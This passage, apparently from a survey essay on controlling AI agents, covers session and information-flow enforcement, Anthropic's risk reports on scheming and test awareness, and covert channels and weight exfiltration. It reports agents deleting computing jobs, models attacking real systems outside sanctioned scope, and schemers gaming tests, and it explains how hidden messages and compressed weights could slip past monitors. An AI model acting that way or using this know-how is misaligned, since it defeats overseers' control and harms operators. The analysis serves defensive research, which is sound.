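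They also used nine language models as judges, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to test the difference between watching one run and comparing two. They wrote ten versions of the scheduling case and presented each three times, for 30 trials per model. In every trial the judge ruled separately on six actions, three from each run. Eight judges never blocked any of them. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked an action in 3 trials, compared with 1 of 30 in a harmless control, probably out of caution about single steps. When the same models saw both runs side by side, eight flagged the problem in all 30 trials, and Llama-4-Maverick did so in 17. All nine had blocked an obvious violation, an instruction to forward material to an outsider, in every trial.

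These results illustrate the theorem more than they test it. The judges were right to approve each action, because it was acceptable on the information they had. The experiment also shows that missing information was the obstacle for eight of the nine models, since they recognized the problem once they could compare runs. The counts don't show how often the models would flag a harmless pair of runs, which an operator would need to know before relying on the models.

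### Rules that cover a whole session

Defenders of enforcement have a good reply to the single-run cases: rules can take account of earlier actions, as FORGE's do. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) develops this reply for agents that pass work to other agents. Its system sorts every tool call into a few types, such as reading confidential data or sending something outside the company. Operators list pairs of types that must not both occur in a session, along with longer forbidden sequences. Before each action runs, software outside the model compares it with the session's record.

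Muruaga proves that no sequence of admitted actions can produce a prohibited outcome if three conditions hold. For every prohibited outcome, the operators must have listed a pair of action types that the outcome requires. The list must stay fixed during the session, and the software must decide on actions one at a time. To produce a prohibited outcome, the agent would have to take both actions in a listed pair, but when it proposed the second, the record would already contain the first, so the software would reject the second.

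Muruaga tested the checks on AgentDojo, the benchmark of hijacking attacks that Palumbo and colleagues also used. The evaluation assumed the worst about the model by inserting the attack into the agent's actions after the first legitimate step, so the model's good behaviour could not affect the result. Attempts to steal data succeeded between 75% and 100% of the time without the checks, depending on the setting, and never succeeded with them. Most of the protection against other attacks came from a further check, which compares actions with a task declared in advance. The success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destruction of data and from 90.5% to 12.1% for manipulation, such as creating false calendar entries.

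With the protection, agents completed their users' tasks less often. Muruaga measured this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 949 pairs of a task and an attack. In one version, a simulated person approved high-impact actions, and in the other the system refused them.

| Setting (combinations) | No checks | Checks, with simulated approval | Checks, approval refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace (560) | 96.2% | 86.7% | 81.5% |
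| Banking (144) | 68.8% | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| Travel (140) | 59.8% | 60.0% | 55.7% |
| Slack messaging (105) | 73.0% | 60.0% | 56.5% |

Overall, the loss was 8.6 percentage points with simulated approval and 13.9 without it. An operator might well accept a loss of that size to stop data theft, but the 8.6-point figure probably understates the burden of requiring approval, since real approvals take people's time.

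The guarantee covers only the combinations on the list. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list used for another benchmark, InjecAgent, successful data theft rose from zero to 39.9%. Muruaga proposes a coverage score to help people write complete lists, but the score counts only the harmful outcomes they thought to write down. The record also resets each session, so the system can't detect a combination spread over two sessions, which matters for an agent that works for months. The evaluation also didn't include an adversary that spreads its efforts over many turns or adapts when the system refuses an action, as a scheming agent could.

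A larger gap is harm that needs no combination of actions. InjecAgent includes 510 attacks that do damage directly instead of stealing data. Even with a complete list of combinations, 60.4% of them succeeded, because they consisted of a single action within the agent's permissions. Of the 18 attacks that survived in AgentDojo, 14 succeeded because the harmful action was of the same type as one the task required. Muruaga describes this as the limit of the approach, which controls what authority an agent can exercise and in what combinations, but does not determine whether a single authorized action is the right one.

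Operators can forbid a pair of actions only if honest work doesn't need both, which mostly rules out this safeguard for the maintenance agent. The agent has to read the repository to write patches, so the company can't forbid that pair, even though a harmful patch requires the same two steps as a useful one. The company could forbid the agent from both reading code and sending status messages, but the agent could then never report on its work.

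### Rules that follow information

Enforcement can also track the flow of information. FORGE, for example, traces which events could have influenced an action. Other systems label data by source and sensitivity, then use the labels to block actions that would send protected data to the wrong place. CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues, separates control flow (which steps the agent takes) from data flow (the material those steps handle), so a malicious web page can supply material for a step without choosing the next step. It also attaches capabilities to data to prevent exfiltration.

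CaMeL addresses Hardy's problem well because it stops outsiders from using the agent's authority. It protects less against a scheming agent. Separating the plan from the data keeps the data from changing the plan, but if the model that writes the plan is the adversary, the plan may already contain the harmful choice. CaMeL's limits on where data can go would still apply.

Pandey and colleagues worked out which of eight kinds of compositional failure CaMeL and five other designs could each detect. They judged the designs from published descriptions and gave them the benefit of the doubt, so the scores are upper limits, not test results. Asking a person to approve each tool call covered none of the eight. CaMeL covered five. It missed disclosures that add up over time and some labelled flows between domains. Fides and SAFEFLOW did best, covering seven each. All six designs missed the two-run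 purpose failure.

Labels on confidential data don't catch an agent that uses the data to make a decision without including it in the output. If an agent copies confidential information into an email, the label stays attached to the text and enforcement can block the message. But if a scheduling assistant offers slot 11 because of that information, the message contains only a slot number, which the assistant may share. The developers of Fides, a system that uses such labels, acknowledge that it doesn't prevent this. A system could label everything the agent decides after reading protected material, but Pandey and colleagues say it would then reject nearly every later disclosure, including harmless ones.

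An operator who wants to detect these failures can accept the false alarms, compare runs as they happen, or audit the agent afterwards on matched cases. To compare runs, the operator has to run the agent again with the protected facts changed, and someone has to decide which facts to change and which differences count. An audit also depends on the agent behaving the same way during the audit as it does at work, which a scheming agent might not do.

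Prevention is more dependable where it is possible. The operator can give the part of the system that writes the disclosure only the information it is entitled to use. If a separate program reduced the calendar to free and busy slots before the assistant saw it, the assistant could not reveal why someone was busy, whatever its aims. Pandey and colleagues identify two drawbacks, an extra execution and the loss of any help the hidden information would have given. Without that information, the scheduling assistant might choose a few bad meeting times. The maintenance company could likewise use a program that never sees the code to send the status messages, which would then be less informative. But it can't hide the code from the agent that has to repair it.

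Even a system that met the strict standard of noninterference would let someone work out unauthorized information from information they are authorized to have. Goguen and Meseguer called this the aggregation problem and excluded it from their approach. More than forty years later, Surapani and colleagues list limits on aggregation among the main unresolved gaps in controlling agents.

None of this shows that agents commonly exploit the gap. In their third study, Pandey and colleagues audited Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 80 scheduling episodes in which only the hidden reason varied. They found no leak, which puts the leak rate on this task at no more than 3.7% with 95% confidence. Two other tests, on forwarding documents to outsiders and on exceeding consent, also found no failures, but with ten episodes each they could exclude only rates above 26%. The software used in the scheduling audit had at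 first appeared to find a hidden signal, but when the researchers read the raw outputs, they saw that the assistant had offered the same slots in both conditions and that the software had reacted to a difference in wording. They warn that the absence of leaks is specific to this model and may not hold for the next one.

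## The view that the agent's motives and abilities decide the risk

Pandey and colleagues found no leaks when they audited the scheduling assistant, although its permissions would have allowed them. On the third view, the risk depends mostly on whether agents have hostile aims and enough skill to pursue them unnoticed, because the most useful agents already have wide authority.

Anthropic's risk reports rely on this view without stating it as a principle. The *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers a model called Claude Mythos Preview, acknowledges that the model has the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions the company worries about. Anthropic therefore needs evidence about the model itself, because it can't dismiss any of these threats just by pointing to limits on what the model can reach.

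### Two factors

Let *S* mean that the agent is scheming, and let *H* be the harm it does. The risk from scheming is

Risk = P(*S*) × E[*H* | *S*],

which is the probability that the agent is scheming multiplied by the expected harm if it is. Evidence about alignment, meaning how well a model's aims match those its developers intended, bears on P(*S*). An approved action set bears on E[*H* | *S*]. If enforcement works, the expected harm can't exceed the residual harm *M* that the list allows, so

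Risk ≤ P(*S*) × *M*.

Restricting the list of approved actions further doesn't make an agent less likely to scheme, and a bad patch could do just as much damage after a clean audit.

For the maintenance agent's computing budget, *M* is $6,000 over 30 days. If the company thought there was a 1% chance that the agent was scheming, its expected loss through this route would be at most $60. Nobody has a figure for patches, but if *M* were $10 million, the same 1% would give an expected loss of up to $100,000. The company could reduce this to $10,000 by cutting *M* to $1 million, or by finding evidence that lowered the probability to 0.1%. The formula gives the same result either way, but in the second case the company could still lose $10 million, and it would be relying on an estimate that is hard to check.

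The factors also affect each other. A more capable agent can do more damage with the same permissions, and people give more permissions to an agent they trust. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model but said it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any of its models, because of its increased capabilities. If a new model were half as likely to scheme as the old one but could do three times the harm, the risk would rise by half.

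Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* divides the problem slightly differently. A model causes harm only if it attempts a harmful action and succeeds, so the report assesses alignment (whether the model will try) separately from monitoring and security (whether it would succeed). A scheming agent might wait indefinitely for a good opportunity, so even if an attempt is unlikely, scheming may be more likely. Neither assessment measures how much harm a successful attempt would do. Anthropic addressed severity in advance by concentrating on very large threats, such as one that raises the likelihood of a global catastrophe by 50% or more.

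### From the pilot to Mythos Preview

In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) released Anthropic's first report of this kind, as a pilot for assessments that company policy might later require. In it, Anthropic (2025) claimed that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that needed more than tens of minutes of autonomous work, and that on such tasks it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning or evidence of its actions, even when asked to. Anthropic also claimed that the model was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across interactions.

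Two of these claims concern ability and one concerns motives. Together they led Anthropic to rate the risk as very low but not completely negligible. The evidence was strongly reassuring about plans that require long, reliable and secret work, but less so about harm from a single action. Anthropic's staff couldn't agree on a numerical probability because they didn't think anyone understood the routes to harm well enough. They also expected that models might fairly soon be able to subvert many of the assessments and safeguards the pilot relied on.

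Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, makes four general claims:

- a model trained under the company's current practices is relatively unlikely to have dangerous coherent misaligned goals, meaning goals it would pursue consistently across many situations;
- the company's alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6;
- Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from that assessment;
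- its limited ability to reason without leaving a readable trace and to carry out complex long-term plans makes ambitious harm very difficult while safeguards are in place.

The second claim depends on the third, because an assessment that finds no problems is weak evidence about a model that could have deceived the assessors. Anthropic accepts that none of the first three claims is enough on its own. It also considers its case weaker against context-dependent misalignment, in which a model adopts a dangerous goal only in a narrow set of situations.

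Anthropic bases the first claim partly on experience with similar earlier models. People had used those models widely, including for important work, without seeing the warning signs that coherent hostile goals would probably have produced. Researchers had also tried to create misaligned models on purpose. In one project, they used heavy-handed training to give a model a hidden objective, then needed further intensive training to stop it from readily confessing. Small departures from normal training therefore seem unlikely to produce a subtle schemer by accident, although most of these experiments used less capable models than Opus 4.6.

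Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also from February, extends the assessment to the whole company, including models that only its staff use. It repeats the sabotage argument and the rating of "very low but not negligible", and also covers automated research and chemical and biological weapons. For each risk, it assesses how much Anthropic's systems add to the danger from other developers and how large the danger would be if every developer had similar models and practices.

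The continuity argument had weakened by April because Mythos Preview was a larger advance over Opus 4.6 than earlier models had been over their predecessors. Anthropic therefore gave less weight to its experience with past models. Anthropic had also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, which it judged tolerable at this level of ability but not for much more capable models. It changed its risk rating to "very low, but higher than for previous models".

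In the *Alignment Risk Update*, Anthropic concedes that a clean record would not be enough evidence of alignment if a misaligned model had decided it couldn't risk getting caught. Anthropic argues that models no more capable than Opus 4.6 would be very unlikely to reach this strategy without earlier failures that gave them away, and adds that limited examination of recent models' internal workings gives further reassurance. The argument about earlier failures is plausible if abilities improve gradually, but as worded it covers only models up to Opus 4.6's level of capability and doesn't directly cover Mythos Preview.

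### The August model and its eight pathways

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August focuses on Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model called Model 2. It separates misalignment that the company already knows about from two unknown kinds: pervasive misalignment, which would appear across a broad range of inputs, and context-dependent misalignment. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes its method of splitting each kind of risk into three factors. In symbols,

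Risk = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *p*<sub>*i*</sub> × *h*<sub>*i*</sub> × *u*<sub>*i*</sub>,

where *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability that misalignment of kind *i* occurs, *h*<sub>*i*</sub> is the expected harm if it does, and *u*<sub>*i*</sub> is the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. As thezvi says, this is true by definition and helps only if somebody can estimate the terms.

The report fills them in with eight claims. The most important is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight on purpose. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, which goes through the argument in detail, explains that several other claims depend on this one because they treat the absence of observed misalignment as evidence that there is little of it. Three claims are that known misalignment does little expected harm, that unknown pervasive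 misalignment is very unlikely, and that unknown context-dependent misalignment carries low expected harm. Two concern mitigation, which Anthropic considers likely for harm from known or context-dependent misalignment but only "somewhat likely" for harm from pervasive misalignment. The last two are that the list of threats is sufficient and that there is little risk of someone deliberately engineering a misaligned model.

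The list contains eight pathways to catastrophe. The pilot had nine, including leaks meant to damage Anthropic itself, which was the pathway it could least rule out but also the furthest from direct catastrophe. The April update used six because Mythos Preview wasn't on general release, so Anthropic set aside the two that involve outside organizations. The August report's main arguments for mitigation, as *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes them, apply to groups of pathways:

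| Pathways | Why Anthropic expects mitigation |
|---|---|
| Holding back effort across safety research | Unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself, and people could catch it |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research; hidden weaknesses in code that help future misaligned models; corrupted training data for future models | A model would probably need several attempts, monitoring would probably catch at least one, and staff could then respond |
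| A model copying itself out of the company and running independently; an unauthorized copy that keeps running inside it | Staff would probably stop it before it caused catastrophic harm |
| Undermining research at other AI developers; undermining decisions in major governments | Outside use is probably smaller in volume and more cautious |

Anthropic also has measures that block actions before they take effect. These include security for model weights (the files that contain a trained model), sandboxes, review of code changes, and classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous activity).

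An approved action set would help with some of these pathways much more than others. Copying a model out of the company or starting an unauthorized copy would normally require a forbidden action, so working enforcement should prevent both. But an agent can hold back effort without taking any forbidden action, and one with permission to write code or prepare training data could do either job badly using only approved actions. For these pathways, the case for safety depends on the agent's aims and on people noticing bad work.

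The argument about repeated attempts is stronger than it may appear. Suppose monitoring has a 5% chance of catching any one attempt, and the chances are independent. Over 50 attempts, the probability of catching at least one is

1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup> ≈ 92%.

The chance of detecting a single attempt is still only 5%, which is why the pilot was less reassuring about one-off actions. The calculation also assumes that a bad action looks different from a good one. If reviewers can't tell that a patch is harmful, the chance of detection is close to zero, and repeated attempts raise it very little. Similarly, thezvi objects that the dangerous kind of misalignment might not stand out from the kinds that staff already see and tolerate.

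Incomplete monitoring weakens the argument further. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary with a cybersecurity focus, notes that monitoring covered only part of Anthropic's internal use. In one incident, an agent outside that coverage deleted a large number of computing jobs, and staff learned of the incident from the deletion itself. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record that could confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from getting around permission checks.

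### From "very low" to "low"

In June 2026, Anthropic still rated the alignment risk from Mythos 5 as "very low". In the model's system card, which describes its tests and safeguards, Anthropic (2026) corrected a summary that had called the risk "low". Two months later, Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in its company-wide report.

In a later document on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributes the change to "increased uncertainty" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. The disclosures included a test by the UK AI Security Institute that deliberately gave models internet access and removed their normal safeguards. Of 122 runs across several models, ten led to unsanctioned actions against real targets, mostly by Mythos 5. Anthropic hadn't yet seen the transcripts when it published its report.

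The higher rating wasn't based on a new argument that the risk was greater. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes the August report's statement that its arguments "likely still support" a "very low" rating. The article also reports that senior people at Anthropic disagreed about the change.

In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covered four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outsiders' systems. Each model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. An automated search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents but missed the fourth because it didn't cover the relevant transcripts. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review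 the 9.2 million that a first stage flagged, and found nothing else as severe.

The agents in these incidents weren't confined to a working list of approved actions, so the incidents don't measure residual harm. It is also hard to infer motives from them. A model that attacks a system because it believes the system is simulated may have no hostile aims, but an observer can't distinguish it by its actions alone from a model that would attack anyway. The incidents do show that developers can be wrong about an agent's confinement and take months to find out. This counts against relying on the agent's good behaviour or on an untested enforcement system.

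Developers also act on evidence about ability alone. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model in August because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities. A developer can take such a step without suspecting the model of scheming, because even a small probability of hostile aims or human misuse can justify it if the possible harm is large enough.

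### Who checks the developer

Most of the judgements in these reports are Anthropic's own. The ratings are words without numerical definitions, and thezvi, who would call the August risk "medium", points out that nobody has defined the boundary between "low" and "medium". Some of the evidence also comes from Anthropic's models. For the Opus 4.6 report, Claude Opus 4.5 scored the company's training environments for incentives to seek power or broad influence. The scoring failed to run on a few environments, and none of the others scored above 18 out of 100.

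Anthropic also had Mythos 5 review the August report. According to The Next Web, the model disclosed its conflict of interest and called the misalignment section largely faithful. It also said one part was more reassuring than the full record supported and objected to the complete removal of an incident it considered especially informative. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. The criticisms are useful, but the review can't offer much reassurance to someone who doubts Claude's honesty.

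The main outside reviewer is METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models. It reviewed the pilot alongside an internal Anthropic team. A METR employee later spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring for weaknesses and found several new ones, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's assessment of the August argument. The reviewers describe it as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the publication process. Reviewers with this access can check whether the reasoning is coherent, but not whether the underlying records are complete. A later post by thezvi, *Anthropic Versus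 Anthropic*, summarizes METR's position as questioning the report's methodology while agreeing that the risk is low.

METR had much greater access when it examined a different part of the August report, on the danger that AI might speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on July 15 was low. But it thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a doubling in the pace of progress because of AI. Anthropic held that its research had become significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

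This matters for the scheming argument because both assessments depend on knowing what the models can do. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers the February report, points out that Anthropic based its conclusion about Opus 4.6 primarily on a survey of 16 employees. The company's tests of autonomous ability had mostly become too easy to distinguish one model from the next. If the case for trusting an agent depends partly on the limits of its abilities, that case weakens once tests can no longer find those limits.

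### Agents that recognize tests

A scheming agent that knew when it was under test could behave well until the test ended. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how much this would matter. Let *T* mean that the agent passes an alignment assessment. Then

P(*S* | *T*) = P(*T* | *S*) P(*S*) / [P(*T* | *S*) P(*S*) + P(*T* | not *S*) P(not *S*)].

Suppose an operator thinks there is a 5% chance that an agent is scheming, and honest agents pass a test 95% of the time. If scheming agents pass only 10% of the time, a pass reduces the chance that the agent is scheming to about 0.6%. If they recognize the test and pass 90% of the time, a pass reduces it only to about 4.7%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that the value of a clean result depends on how often a schemer would fail, which nobody can measure directly without known schemers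 to test.

One limitation listed in the August report is that test awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. Anthropic argues that such awareness only partly undermines its alignment assessment, and that it has tested the assessment process under demanding conditions. In reply, thezvi says that awareness would undermine the assessment more if the model were dangerously misaligned. This matters here because P(*T* | *S*) concerns only scheming agents. Evidence that typical models rarely change their behaviour in tests doesn't establish how often a scheming one would.

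The pilot responds in more detail to the concern that a model might be hiding its abilities. Anthropic had trained Opus 4 hard to perform well, so consistent underperformance would have been difficult to keep up. Pretending to be unreliable would also have been a poor strategy, because staff used the model less and gave it less authority when it was unreliable. Opus 4 also fitted a gradual trend across models, so deception would have required a quick jump from truly unreliable models to highly reliable ones that were willing to fake unreliability. Finally, the pilot's tests of covert sabotage monitored the model's reasoning in some form, and Anthropic thought it unlikely that Opus 4 could have spotted the tests and planned a deception without any visible reasoning.

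These arguments were reasonable for Opus 4 but are weaker for its successors, which can work longer without help and which staff already trust with more authority. While finishing the pilot, Anthropic noticed warning signs of test awareness in two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Examining a model's internal workings might provide better evidence, since it doesn't depend only on what the model chooses to do. The other option is to limit *M*, for example with a spending cap, which still applies to an agent that recognizes every test.

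### What a low rating leaves open

An agent that schemed consistently without anyone noticing would have unknown pervasive misalignment. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* tabulates the August report's entry for each factor. For this kind of misalignment, it lists the probability as "very low", the unmitigated share as "somewhat low", and the expected harm if it occurred as "not mentioned". The argument multiplies a very low probability by an expected harm that it doesn't estimate, so an operator can't learn from the overall rating how bad a run might be if the agent schemed using only approved actions.

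Anthropic mainly replies that such an agent is very unlikely to exist. It regards pervasive misalignment as a worst case and relies more on the harm never arising than on its own ability to limit it, though it still considers mitigation somewhat likely. thezvi disagrees about mitigation, because people are unlikely to mitigate misalignment they haven't detected. That objection applies to review and monitoring, but not to a spending cap or a sandbox, which work without detection.

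The ratings also leave out most ordinary losses. If the maintenance agent cost its operator $10 million by putting a flaw into a product, the loss wouldn't count as catastrophic harm in Anthropic's sense, so a rating of "low" could be accurate even if such a loss were likely. Nor do the ratings all measure exactly the same risk, because the February reports include innocent mistakes in especially high-stakes situations, whereas the April update excludes "honest mistakes".

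The company running the maintenance agent can still use such a report as some evidence that P(*S*) is small for the models and date it covers. But the company would have to estimate the possible damage itself, because that depends on what its software does, who relies on it, and how closely anyone reads the patches.

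## How much information can leave through approved outputs

The maintenance company can calculate how much information its agent could send through a fixed set of status messages, though it can't quantify the harm a patch might do. It can do this calculation without estimating the agent's motives or skill, and the result holds even if the agent shares a secret code with someone who reads the messages.

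### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Lampson asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data without the data reaching the program's owner. He assumed that the operating system already blocked unauthorized access. The program could still harm the customer by doing its job badly or by leaking the data. Lampson wrote that incorrect outputs give the customer some evidence of bad work, but a leak generally leaves no sign.

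One of Lampson's examples is the bill for running the program. The program's owner has to receive a copy, so the program can pass information through it. Lampson estimated that restricting the form of bills could reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", and that eliminating it would take more far-reaching measures. He classed the bill as a legitimate channel because the program has a proper reason to use it. He reserved the term "covert channel" for things not meant to carry information, such as the program's effect on how busy the computer is. Later writers often apply the term to any route that carries information in violation of the security policy, which would include a hidden meaning in an approved status message.

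Lampson's full remedy was "masking", in which the customer decides everything the program puts into these channels. The customer would calculate the bill from published prices, and the owner could refuse the job. The operating system would have to make the program's visible effects match what the customer specified, even if that meant slowing the program down. Lampson warned that this could take substantial resources. A customer who could accept some leakage could use fewer resources by limiting the channel's capacity, the highest rate at which it can carry information without error. An approved action set with eight fixed messages limits capacity in this way.

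### Counting the choices

Suppose an agent makes *T* choices, each among *k* options, and someone outside sees all of them. The agent can produce *k*<sup>*T*</sup> different sequences. To send any message of *n* bits without error, it needs a different sequence for each of the 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible messages, so

2<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ *k*<sup>*T*</sup>, and therefore *n* ≤ *T* log<sub>2</sub> *k*.

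The maintenance agent chooses among eight templates up to 100 times a day. Each choice carries at most log<sub>2</sub> 8 = 3 bits, which gives a limit of

100 × 3 = 300 bits a day.

An agent could send out a 256-bit encryption key in one day, using 86 of its 100 messages. One terabyte, a plausible size for the weights of a large model, is 8 trillion bits. Sending that much at 300 bits a day would take about 73 million years.

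The 300-bit limit assumes that the reader sees only which templates arrive and in what order. Letting the agent send fewer than 100 messages adds only about 0.2 bits. But if the reader can see the second at which each message arrives, the timing of 100 messages over a day can carry about 1,100 more bits, which would more than quadruple the limit. The company can prevent this by releasing messages on a fixed schedule. Spending also carries information, as Lampson's bill did. A daily total between $0 and $200, to the nearest cent, can take 20,001 values, so it can convey up to 14 bits to anyone who sees the bill.

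In practice the agent may have much less freedom than the formula allows. If one template means that the tests passed and another that they failed, an honest agent must send the true one, and someone who checks the facts can catch a false report. When only one template would be true, *k* is 1 and the formula gives log<sub>2</sub> 1 = 0 bits. Masking also works by removing the program's choice.

Counting options is less useful for ordinary text, because the number of possible texts is enormous and most of them would look like nonsense. A better measure is entropy, the average number of bits needed to record which of several possibilities occurred. If possibility *i* has probability *p*<sub>*i*</sub>, the entropy is

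*H* = −Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *p*<sub>*i*</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>*i*</sub>.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) explains that a hidden message can't reliably carry more information than the entropy of the text that contains it. The proof uses Claude Shannon's theorem that no code can, on average, record a random choice in fewer bits than the entropy of that choice. If a text could hide more information than its entropy, it would be a code that broke this limit.

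An agent that tries to look normal can send less information. Suppose honest agents send one of the eight templates 90% of the time and the other seven equally often. The entropy falls from 3 bits a message to about 0.75. An agent that had to match this pattern could send only about 75 bits a day, so the 256-bit key would take four days instead of one.

Hidden messages within the entropy limit may be undetectable even in principle. Rinberg and colleagues cite a 2002 theorem by Hopper, Langford and von Ahn showing that, if basic cryptography is secure, some hidden messages can carry nearly as much information as the limit allows while an efficient detector flags them barely more often than it flags innocent outputs. The method in the theorem could take impractically long to run, so the result doesn't show what any present agent can do. But an operator who wants a guarantee has to limit the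 outputs' capacity rather than rely on detection.

### A slow leak of something small

The US Defense Department later gave its suppliers thresholds for covert channel rates. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a section of the security standard known as the Orange Book, treats more than 100 bits a second as a high rate because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It considers channels below 1 bit a second acceptable in most settings, since removing them can be costly and can slow the system for legitimate users. It also recommends that systems be able to audit the use of any channel that may exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds.

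The maintenance agent's 300 bits a day is about 0.0035 bits a second, far below all of these thresholds. At 1 bit a second, the 256-bit key would leave in just over four minutes, while a terabyte would take more than 2,500 years even at 100 bits a second. An operator can therefore tell little about the danger from these thresholds without also knowing how large the secret is.

Moskowitz and Kang argue in *Covert Channels* that capacity alone doesn't measure the threat, and propose using a "small message criterion" alongside capacity. *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement* distinguishes systems whose security fails if a small, fixed amount of information gets out from those whose security fails only if information leaves at a high enough continuous rate. A store of encryption keys is the first kind, and a store of model weights is closer to the second.

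A small leak can also do serious harm. Someone who already holds an encrypted copy of a customer database needs only the key to read all of it. A single bit could reveal whether a company plans to accept a takeover offer. Capacity limits only how much information leaves, so an operator still has to ask which 300 bits would do the most damage.

Slowing a leak helps the company if the secret loses its value over time. If the company let the agent send only four messages an hour, the limit would be 12 bits an hour, and a 256-bit key would take more than 21 hours to leak. A password that long would be out of date before it had fully leaked if the company changed it every 12 hours. Changing a key doesn't protect encrypted data that an outsider has already copied, because the old key still decrypts that copy.

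To send a longer secret, the agent would have to keep track of how much it had already sent. Lampson required a confined program to have no memory from one call to the next, which would interrupt this plan. The maintenance agent doesn't meet that requirement even if each run starts fresh, because it can read its own earlier patches in the repository.

Patches can also carry much more information than the messages. A patch of 10,000 characters, each chosen from the 95 on a standard keyboard, could carry at most 10,000 × log<sub>2</sub> 95, or about 66,000 bits. The real capacity is much lower because the code has to work and look reasonable to a reviewer. But if just 1% of those bits were usable, one patch could carry more information than two days of status messages. Whether this matters depends on who sees the code. If the repository is private, only the company's own staff and systems can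 read the patch, whereas anyone can read a patch to an open-source project.

An operator therefore has to add up every route that reaches the same outsider. According to a 1993 guide in *The Rainbow Books*, a series of US government security manuals, analysing each channel separately isn't enough to find the maximum rate when a sender can use several at once. *SC-31*, an entry in the security catalogue of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls for organizations to identify possible covert channels and estimate their maximum bandwidth. The institute's baselines don't include this entry, even for high-impact systems, so current US guidance leaves the work optional for most systems.

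### Upload limits for model weights

Model weights are so large that limiting uploads can help protect them, whereas a password is too small to protect this way. Ryan Greenblatt developed this point in 2024 in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. An attacker who controls every server in a data centre still can't send the weights out faster than the outgoing cables allow. Enforcing that limit is simpler than keeping a skilled attacker off every machine.

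A limit on outgoing data can't be lower than the traffic customers need, so Greenblatt compared a model's size with the amount of text it would generate over its lifetime. He assumed a model is trained on about 20 tokens (short pieces of text) for each of its parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. He expected a developer's best model to process at most 10 or 100 times as many tokens in use as in training, because with more demand than that, it would make sense to spend more on training a better model. Most of those tokens would be prompts, which don't have to leave the data centre. He concluded that the total data leaving probably wouldn't exceed the model's size by more than a few orders of magnitude.

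Greenblatt gave about a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply ensure that stealing a model would require getting past the building's physical security. He gave about 60% to the weaker claim that the limits would be a useful line of defence. He said he wasn't a security expert, and that developers had private information about how much text a model produces relative to its size, which the proposal depends on. He expected the proposal to work less well for cheaper models, which produce far more text for their size. An attacker inside the data centre could still use the model there without stealing it.

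A simple formula shows what each side can change. Let *M* be the number of bits the attacker has to send, *U* the upload limit in bits a day, and *f* the fraction of uploads the attacker can use. The theft takes

*M* / (*U* × *f*) days.

If a service sends out one terabyte a day and an attacker could use all of it, the attacker could copy out a one-terabyte model in a day. But customers would notice if they stopped receiving useful answers, so a patient attacker has to use a much smaller fraction *f* of the output.

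Defenders can lower *U* by compressing the model's answers. In Greenblatt's scheme, a weaker model whose loss the developer could accept runs outside the protected area. It can predict much of what the stronger model will write, so the cable has to carry only the rest. He thought a hundredfold reduction, to about 0.1 bits per token, was plausible, but described himself as "radically uncertain".

Attackers can lower *M* by compressing the weights. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) point out that ordinary compression must leave a model that runs efficiently, while a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with further training. They shrank a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 1.15 bits per parameter, and after repair its accuracy on a standard knowledge test was only 1.6% lower. They call this 16-fold compression, though going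 from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. Their abstract claims that attackers could achieve 16- to 100-fold compression. They suggest that 160-fold may be possible for a 70-billion-parameter model, but infer this from how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, not from testing a repaired model.

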